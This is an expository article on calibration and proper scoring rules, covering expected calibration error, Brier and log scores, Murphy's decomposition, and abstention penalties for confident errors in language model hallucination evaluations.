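# Proper scoring rules, penalties for confident errors, and why expected calibration error is hard to drive to zero

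## Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If rain falls on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at 30 percent. Much of the early work on calibration comes from meteorology. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to classifiers and language models. Language models are the systems behind chatbots, and they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

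A scoring rule scores a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual single-number summary of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In theory, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Real models do not reach zero, for reasons that depend on what ECE averages over.

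### Where a model's confidence comes from

A model answers a question and gives a confidence, which is its probability that the answer is correct. The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The confidence refers to the answer the model gave, so a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia with confidence 0.2 has given a wrong answer but a fairly sensible confidence.

Checking an answer is easy when a reference answer exists, as in multiple-choice tests, mathematics problems with a final number, or code that has to pass tests. It is much less clear what "correct" means for an essay or a long explanation, or which probability would count as the confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) treat this as an open research problem in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Nearly all the numbers in this field come from questions with short,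 checkable answers.

The confidence can come from the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68. Longer answers get smaller products because of their length, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.88 for the same example. The confidence therefore depends on which convention is used. Both conventions also start from the probability of one particular wording, and a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same fact. A variant called P(True) avoids some of these problems by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true, and using the probability of the token "True"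 as the confidence.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among repeated samples, without access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose. They ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers match. If eight out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.8. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) surveys these methods and describes the intuition behind them, that a confident model should give stable answers. But a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so some researchers compare answers across different models instead.

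Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model writes out as a number or phrase, such as "I am 80% sure". It works for almost any task, and it is the kind chatbot users read. But it changes with the wording of the prompt, and a poor result can mean either that the model has no good internal estimate or that it has one and expresses it badly.

The three sources can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes one confidence score by averaging over the ten digits that could come next where the model writes its confidence, weighting each by its probability. It computes another by taking a majority vote over several samples (four by default, 32 on a set of competition mathematics problems) and averaging the verbalized confidences of the samples that agree with the winning answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in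 *Calibration Is Not Enough*, add two more families: separate models trained to predict whether an answer is right, and small classifiers that take the model's internal states as input.

Nobody has settled which source of confidence is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that verbalized confidence was better calibrated than probabilities from sampling. The paper also reports that in 2024 Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than verbalized confidence. The ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same. An ECE figure for a language model therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence was used to calculate it.

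### Calibration, true ECE and measured ECE

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the standard verbal definition, the one in the rain example above: of the events to which a forecaster gives 30 percent, 30 percent happen in the long run. For a model that answers questions, the condition is

P(correct | c) = c, for every confidence c that the model gives.

The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that it came with confidence c. When the equation holds, four in five of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. The equation applies to a whole population of questions, so no single answer can satisfy or violate it, and a model may satisfy it on one population but not another.

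True ECE is the average size of the violation:

true ECE = E |P(correct | c) − c|

The expectation E is an average over the model's confidence levels, each weighted by how often the model gives it. Because of the absolute value, errors in opposite directions do not cancel, as when a model is 10 points too confident at 0.9 and 10 points too cautious at 0.6.

One cannot compute this from a list of graded answers, since P(correct | c) is a probability and the list holds only ones and zeros. It gets worse if the confidences are fine-grained. A model that gives 0.8137 to one answer and 0.8142 to another may give each value exactly once, and the share of correct answers at that value is then either 0 or 1. The usual way out is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and treat each bin as if it held one confidence:

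measured ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|, summed over the bins b

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct, and conf_b their average confidence. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 40 of the answers have confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.86. If 31 of the 40 are correct, the bin's accuracy is 0.775 and the gap is 0.085. The bin holds a fifth of all answers, so it adds 0.017 to the measured ECE.

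The ECE formula does not specify the bins, so researchers choose them. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, used ten bins. Some researchers make the bins equally wide, while others put the same number of answers in each, and the two methods can give different ECEs for the same answers. Papers tend to use "ECE" for both the population quantity and its binned estimate, but the distinction matters when explaining why ECE is not zero.

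A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, with one point or bar for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, because fewer answers are correct than the confidence implies, and points above it mean underconfidence. In an illustration by Naeini and colleagues, events with a predicted probability of 0.5 happen about 57 percent of the time, so the curve passes a little above the diagonal there. Measured ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin. A large gap may come from only three answers, so it helps to print a histogram of the confidences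 next to the diagram.

### One hundred questions, three reporters

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct, and on the other 50 it has a 0.5 chance. On average it gets 45 of the first group right and 25 of the second, 70 in all. Three reporters assign confidences to these answers. The honest reporter gives 0.9 on the first group and 0.5 on the second. The constant reporter gives 0.7 every time. The overconfident reporter gives 0.99 on the first group and 0.8 on the second.

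| Reporter | Confidence on the 0.9 questions | Confidence on the 0.5 questions | True ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Constant | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.195 | 0.74 |

The honest reporter has no gap in either group. The overconfident reporter is off by 0.09 on half the questions and by 0.30 on the other half, an average of 0.195.

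The constant reporter has a true ECE of exactly zero, because it gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.7 and a randomly chosen answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. This follows from the definition of ECE and does not depend on the binning. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make it about a language model with these same numbers. An ECE of zero does not show that the confidences are informative, since a user who wants to know which answers to double-check learns nothing when every confidence is 0.7.

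The constant reporter does not separate answers that are likely to be right from answers that are not. The common measure of this separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, 70 correct and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. For the honest reporter, the correct answer has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the two confidences are equal in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850 pairs. Its AUROC is therefore (1,125 + 850/2) / 2,100 = 0.74. For the constant reporter, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

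AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the confidences, so the overconfident reporter, who inflates both numbers but keeps their order, scores as well as the honest one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two for deployment, because it doesn't show whether the confidences match actual accuracy. That seems right for someone who has to act on a single stated probability. But the overconfident reporter's numbers are easy to correct, since reading every 0.99 as 0.9 and every 0.8 as 0.5 recovers the honest reporter's confidences. No relabelling can recover them from a constant 0.7, which doesn't distinguish the answers more likely to be right from the others.

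A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows the same split on a larger scale. They drew 100,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each. An estimator that always gave 0.5, the overall success rate, had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. One that picked 0 or 1 at random, with the odds set by the question's difficulty, had a much worse ECE of 0.33 but a better AUROC of 0.67. An estimator that gave each question's true chance of success did well on both, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Xia and colleagues are still concerned about this last estimator because it ignores the answer, so it gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

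### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a measure now called the Brier score. He also compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more, it rained only about half the time, so these forecasts were overconfident. Brier added that good agreement between the two would not by itself make forecasts useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

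Dawid's 1982 paper put calibration at the center of a debate about the foundations of probability. The binned formula for ECE reached machine learning largely through Naeini and colleagues in 2015, although Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, trace ECE back to Foster and Vohra in 1997. Naeini's version applied to the probability of one fixed event, such as a patient having a disease. In 2017, Guo and colleagues applied it to a classifier's confidence in whichever answer it had picked, which is the form now used for language models. They compared an old five-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

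Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, call the literature muddled. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found neural networks reasonably calibrated in 2005, Guo and colleagues found them poorly calibrated in 2017, and Minderer and colleagues found newer ones calibrated again in 2021. Both the networks and the test sets had changed between these studies.

### Two reasons for an ECE above zero

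Guo and colleagues state that perfect calibration is impossible in all practical settings. This claim needs to be examined separately for measured ECE and true ECE, because they stay above zero for different reasons.

Measured ECE is subject to sampling error. The honest reporter's true ECE is zero, but 45 and 25 correct answers are only averages. On a particular set of 100 questions, the model might get 43 and 27 right. Those shares, 0.86 and 0.54, are each 0.04 away from the stated confidence, so the measured ECE is 0.04. A larger test set reduces the sampling error.

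True ECE depends on the model. The honest reporter is given its chances of being correct, 0.9 and 0.5, but a real model has to estimate them from limited training data, and its training objective may reward something other than honest confidence. If it reports 0.99 confidence on questions where its chance of being correct is 0.9, the gap of 0.09 will remain even after a million test questions.

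## What makes a scoring rule reward honest confidence

A test or training objective rewards honest confidence if a model that assigns its answer a 0.9 chance of being correct gets its best expected score by reporting 0.9. Some scores that look sensible fail this condition. A few lines of algebra show which ones fail and how the Brier score and ECE are related.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

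Let p be the reporter's belief, the probability it gives to its answer being correct, and let q be the confidence it reports. A scoring rule charges one loss if the answer is correct and another if it is wrong, and both losses depend on q. From the reporter's point of view,

expected loss = p × (loss if correct) + (1 − p) × (loss if wrong)

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report gives a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Strictness matters because a rule that assigns the same loss to every report is also proper, but gives nobody a reason to be honest.

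Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968, though the idea goes back at least to Good in 1952, according to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent literature treats them as losses, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out. The two conventions differ only by a minus sign.

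The sum of two proper rules is also proper, and a proper rule stays proper when you add an amount that depends only on the outcome. A one-point bonus for each correct answer therefore does not change the best confidence to report for a given answer.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

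The reporter cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. The other term, (q − p)², is the expected loss added by misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the reporter's belief is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.34 for reporting 0.8. Small misreports add very little loss because the difference is squared. Reporting 0.99 with a belief of 0.9 raises the expected loss only from 0.09 to 0.098.

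The log loss is −ln q if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its expected value also splits into a part the reporter cannot change and a cost of misreporting:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the belief, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

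KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To show that the divergence is never negative, one can use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Then

−KL(p, q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0

Equality holds only when q = p, so the log score is also strictly proper. It penalizes the misreport above more heavily than the Brier score does. Reporting 0.99 with a belief of 0.9 raises the expected log loss by 44 percent, from 0.325 to 0.470, and the expected Brier score by 9 percent.

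Gruber (2024) notes in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that people often use proper scores without knowing it, and gives mean squared error and cross-entropy as examples. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the log score, and language models are trained with it to predict the next token. This training rewards honest probabilities for tokens, which are different from an honest probability that a finished answer is correct.

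### Rules that pay for exaggeration

Absolute error, the plain distance between q and the outcome, seems a natural alternative to squared error. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, its expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, sets the proof as an exercise. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 if it honestly reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

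The example of 100 questions shows the effect. The honest reporter's average absolute error is 0.34, while the overconfident reporter, who reports 0.99 and 0.8, gets a better score of 0.304.

A reward equal to the probability the reporter gave to the actual outcome has the same fault. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. For an event with two outcomes, it equals one minus the absolute error.

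The zero-one score depends only on whether the outcome the reporter rated more probable happened. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore gets the same expected score from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. The rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it gives the reporter no reason to choose 0.7 over any other number above 0.5.

The less familiar spherical score is also strictly proper. Its reward is q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a correct answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. In the geometric proof, the belief is an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), and the report is an arrow toward (q, 1 − q), scaled to length one. The expected reward is the dot product of the two arrows, which is largest when they point the same way, and they do so only when q = p.

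| Rule | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong | Best report with a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 0.7 |
| Log | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 0.7 |
| Spherical | −q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | −(1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.7 |
| Zero-one | 0 if q > 0.5, else 1 | 1 if q > 0.5, else 0 | Anything above 0.5 |
| Absolute | 1 − q | q | 1 |

(The zero-one row ignores reports of exactly 0.5, which get half credit.)

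Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For example, the Brier skill score for a single event is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's loss to the reference's loss. If the reference forecast is 0.7, its loss is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Dividing by the smaller number makes errors count for more when the event happens, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.93. Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

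### Savage's result

Each proof so far concerns one rule. A general result, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) and prove in a rigorous form, describes all the proper rules at once. It is easier to state with rewards, which here are the losses with a minus sign. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downward, and let G′ be its slope. The rewards

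reward if correct = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

reward if wrong = G(q) − qG′(q)

make a proper rule, and (leaving aside some irregular cases with infinite scores) every proper rule has this form. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches.

The formulas describe the line tangent to the curve at q, which the reporter chooses by reporting q. The line's height at the right-hand edge, where the probability is 1, is the reward for a correct answer, and its height at the left-hand edge is the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is the average of these two heights with weights p and 1 − p, which is the line's height at p. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so this height can't exceed G(p), the height of the curve. The tangent at p reaches G(p), so the reporter gets the highest expected reward by reporting q = p.

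Conversely, every proper scoring rule has a convex G. Under any scoring rule, the expected reward for a given report is a straight line in p. If the rule is proper, honest reporting earns the height of the highest line at each p. G is therefore the upper edge of these lines, which is convex because the lines are straight.

For the Brier score the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p), with slope 2p − 1. Putting these into the formulas gives

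reward if correct = −q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(2q − 1) = −(1 − q)²

reward if wrong = −q(1 − q) − q(2q − 1) = −q²

which are the Brier losses with a minus sign. At q = 0.8 the curve has height −0.16 and slope 0.6, so the tangent ends at −0.04 on the right and −0.64 on the left. At p = 0.5 the tangent's height is −0.34 while the curve's is −0.25. The gap of 0.09 is what a reporter with a belief of 0.5 loses by reporting 0.8, as the earlier calculation also found.

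Absolute error fails because its lines are not tangent to the curve of honest rewards. The line for a report of 0.7 meets the curve at 0.7 but is only half as steep there, so it lies above the curve just to the left. A reporter with a belief of 0.6 therefore expects a higher reward for reporting 0.7 (−0.46) than for reporting honestly (−0.48).

Each curve of this kind gives a strictly proper rule, and the rules differ in which misreports they penalize most. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that acting gains 1 − t if the answer is correct and loses t if it is wrong. The expected gain is p − t, so acting is worthwhile only when p is above t. If a reporter with belief p reports a higher q, users with thresholds between p and q act when they should not, and each loses t − p on average. If every threshold has equal weight, these losses add up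 to (q − p)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty for misreporting. If threshold t has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), they add up to the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Gneiting and Raftery attribute this view of proper rules as weighted collections of yes-or-no decisions to Schervish (1989). The log score gives a decision threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight it gives 0.5, while the Brier score weights them equally. Someone who knows which thresholds users will apply could in principle choose a rule to match, but nobody knows them for a general-purpose chatbot.

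### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A proper score puts calibration and usefulness into one number. The meteorologist Murphy showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Write a for the actual probability of being correct at confidence c, and ā for the overall share of correct answers. The Brier identity above holds with a in place of p and c in place of q, so answers with confidence c have an expected Brier score of a(1 − a) + (c − a)². Averaging over the confidence levels gives

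Brier = E[a(1 − a)] + E[(c − a)²]

The average of a is ā, and the average of a² is ā² plus the variance of a. Substituting these gives three terms:

Brier = E[(c − a)²] − E[(a − ā)²] + ā(1 − ā) = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the actual chance of being correct. Despite the name, a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate likely successes from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers. In the running example, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three reporters.

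| Reporter | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.509 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| Overconfident | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.219 | 0.693 |

The honest and constant reporters both have a true ECE of zero, but the honest reporter's Brier score is better by 0.04, which is its resolution. The overconfident reporter has the same resolution, but its miscalibration penalty is slightly larger than 0.04, so it scores slightly worse than the constant reporter, which always says 0.7.

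Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same terms are differences between Brier scores. The reliability term is the drop in the Brier score from replacing each confidence with the share of correct answers at that confidence. For the overconfident reporter, this lowers the score from 0.219 to the honest reporter's 0.17. Resolution is the difference between 0.17 and 0.21, the score for always reporting the overall share of correct answers.

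Siegert also explains why published terms sometimes don't add up to the Brier score. If researchers sort fine-grained confidences into bins and use each bin's average, they decompose the score of the averages, which can differ from the score of the original confidences. With a single bin, for example, the honest reporter's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the terms add up to 0.21, but the reporter's actual Brier score is 0.17.

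Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition to every strictly proper rule and to events with any finite number of outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg had found a similar result for two outcomes in 1982. Bröcker's version replaces the squared distance with the rule's extra expected penalty for misreporting, and ā(1 − ā) with the rule's entropy. For the overconfident reporter's log score, uncertainty is 0.611, resolution is 0.102 and reliability is 0.184, so the score is 0.611 − 0.102 + 0.184 = 0.693.

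Bröcker used the decomposition to examine whether a better-informed forecaster gets a better score. If one forecaster could imitate another by processing its own forecasts, adding random noise if necessary, it has at least as much resolution as the other under any strictly proper rule. The honest reporter can imitate the constant one by ignoring what it knows, but the constant reporter cannot imitate the honest one. So if both are perfectly calibrated, the better-informed one never scores worse.

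There is no such guarantee when some forecasts are miscalibrated, and the ranking can depend on the rule. A reporter that gives 0.99 on the 0.9 questions and 0.7 on the 0.5 questions has a Brier score of 0.194, better than the constant reporter's 0.21, but a log score of 0.625, worse than the constant reporter's 0.611. Both rules are strictly proper, but they disagree here because the log score penalizes the 0.99 forecasts so heavily when they are wrong.

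### How the Brier score bounds ECE

True ECE is the average size of the gap c − a, and reliability is the average of its square. An average size is never larger than the square root of the average square, because the difference between the average square and the squared average is a variance. Reliability in turn is never larger than the Brier score, since the Brier score is reliability plus E[a(1 − a)], which cannot be negative. Therefore

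true ECE ≤ √reliability ≤ √Brier

For the overconfident reporter, the three numbers are 0.195, 0.221 and 0.468. A model with a Brier score of 0.01 cannot have a true ECE above 0.1. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) proves a longer chain of such inequalities for classifiers with any number of classes.

A low ECE gives no comparable guarantee about the Brier score. When the true ECE is zero, the Brier score can be anything from 0 to 0.25, and anyone can get 0.25 by always reporting 0.5. Gruber and Buettner found a wider gap when they looked at all of a classifier's probabilities, including those for the classes it did not predict. With ten classes, ECE can be zero while the full set of probabilities is off by a root-mean-square distance of at least 0.94.

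The bound is loose when questions are hard. The honest reporter's ECE is zero, yet the square root of its Brier score is 0.41, because most of the score comes from uncertainty that no reporter could remove. The Brier score is more informative about changes in calibration. If a relabelling keeps different confidences different, resolution stays the same, and the change in the Brier score equals the change in reliability. Gruber and Buettner recommend the Brier score for judging such corrections. But relabelling all the overconfident reporter's answers as 0.7 would remove 0.049 of miscalibration and lower the Brier score by only 0.009, because it would also destroy the resolution.

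### When a proper rule does not secure honesty

The proofs that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assume that the reporter wants the best expected score, that it has a belief p to report, and that p stays the same whatever the reporter does. Each of these assumptions can fail, so the proofs don't show that a proper rule is impossible to manipulate.

A contest with a single prize, or a leaderboard on which only first place counts, breaks the assumption that forecasters aim for the best expected score. Suppose ten forecasters predict the same 100 independent events, all ten believe that each event has a 0.7 chance, and the best Brier score wins. If all are honest, they tie and each has one chance in ten. If one of them instead reports 0.71 for every event, that forecaster's expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, but they win outright whenever 71 or more of the events happen, which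 has a probability of about 46 percent. The incentive to exaggerate is even stronger with two such forecasters and one event. Whoever reports the higher probability wins with probability 0.7, so the only stable outcome is that both report 1.

A forecaster's attitude to risk also affects whether honesty is their best strategy. Suppose someone receives one dollar minus the Brier loss, and the value of money to them grows with its square root, so that losing a given sum hurts more than gaining it helps. If their belief is 0.9, their best report is about 0.83, because a less extreme report narrows the gap between the good payment and the bad one. Economists face this problem when they pay people for forecasts. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) note in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that recovering beliefs from such reports requires strong additional assumptions. A training procedure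 that minimises average loss comes closer to the textbook case, which assumes that only the average score matters.

The assumption that there is a belief to report is harder to check for a language model. A model may write "80%" because that phrase is common in its training text, without having an internal estimate. As Bröcker observes, scores can evaluate probabilities from a machine as well as from a person, and the decomposition needs only the confidences and the outcomes. The claim about honesty also requires a belief for the report to match. Savage, following de Finetti, proposed treating the report itself as the definition of the belief, since a person with a single belief would give the same report under every strictly proper rule. This suggests testing whether a model's confidence in the same answer changes when only the scoring rule changes. If it does, the reports do not reveal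 a single p.

When a forecaster can influence the event, scoring can distort the event, the report or both. An honest forecaster who gives the event probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is lowest when the outcome is certain. A project manager who gives a project a 0.6 chance of finishing on time therefore expects a loss of 0.24. The manager can reduce that loss to 0 by making sure the project is late and honestly reporting a probability of 0. A language model has some influence of this kind, because it chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts.

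The forecast with the best expected score can be dishonest when the forecast itself changes the probability of the event. Suppose a confident forecast that a concert will sell out attracts buyers, so that a forecast of q makes the chance of selling out 0.4 + 0.4q. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 2/3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.222. Forecasting 1 raises the chance to only 0.8 but has an expected score of 0.2, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

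Even when all the assumptions hold, a proper rule gives a reporter reason to state its belief sincerely but doesn't ensure that the belief is correct. The overconfident reporter may sincerely believe its 0.99 and 0.8. If so, it expects a Brier score of 0.085 from those numbers and 0.134 from the honest reporter's, so it has no reason to switch. Its actual score is 0.219. The rule penalizes the error, but the reporter must learn from the outcomes before its confidence can improve.

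## How penalties for confident errors change calibration

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) recommends penalizing confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. The post argues that models keep hallucinating, or producing confident falsehoods, partly because most tests count only right answers, so a model can earn points by guessing but not by saying "I don't know."

A score can penalize confident errors in several ways. A fixed deduction for wrong answers, with the option to abstain, rewards a model for using its actual confidence to decide whether to answer. If the Brier score includes an extra penalty for confidence in wrong answers, a model gets its best expected score by reporting less confidence than it has. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, but a model still gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence.

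### A fixed deduction, with the option to abstain

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model assigns probability p to its answer being correct, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above k/(k + 1). For a 1-point deduction, this threshold is 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points, so its threshold is 0.8. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) include a deduction of 100 points, which raises the threshold to 0.99.

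Adam Kalai and colleagues turned this around in 2025, in the research behind OpenAI's post. They start from a confidence threshold t and derive the deduction from it:

correct: 1, abstain: 0, wrong: −t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is then (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the 2026 wording as giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. These are the original scores multiplied by 1 − t, plus t, so the best decision is the same.

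The option to abstain is essential because, if a model must answer every question and state a confidence, a flat deduction for wrong answers affects the best report no more than the flat bonus for correct answers in the previous section.

OpenAI illustrates the problem using results from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns below show OpenAI's percentages, and the last two show the scores we get by applying the deduction to those percentages, in points per 100 questions.

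| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, 24 to 22, but even a very small deduction for errors puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, at any threshold t above about 0.04. Both models score below zero at t = 0.5, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46 percent of the questions it answered (22 out of 48), so its total score is positive only if t is below 0.46. These scores apply the deduction after the fact, and a model that had been told about the deduction in advance might have abstained more.

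### Telling the model the rule

An open-rubric evaluation states the scoring rule in the prompt, while a closed-rubric evaluation withholds it from the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* is a closed-rubric test, because the systems saw only the questions. Such a test measures how often a product abstains by default. Developers who expect to lose 1 point for a wrong answer will build different models from those who expect to lose 9, and which model scores higher depends on the hidden rule.

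If the prompt states the threshold t, answering exactly when p is above t is the best policy at every threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, call this behavioral calibration, following Kalai and colleagues. The model doesn't need to state a probability. An evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer of them as t rises.

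*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. A simple safeguard put each question to the model twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers. The safeguard raised the score under an open rubric and lowered it under a closed one. All four models abstained more when the prompt stated the credit for abstaining. According to Moon, they also abstained more as the threshold t rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

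In other experiments, models responded much less to the stated numbers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that stated deductions from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even when the deduction made answering worthwhile only at confidence above 0.99, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

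Moon's experiment separates the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a model following the rule should abstain more at a higher threshold. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

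To test whether the models failed because they did not know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They apparently could not apply the rule even when told the probability. This is less surprising given that a deduction written in a prompt is only an instruction to a finished model. It becomes an incentive only if training uses it as a reward. Wu and colleagues did train a small model this way, with t in the prompt, and its abstention still did not follow t.

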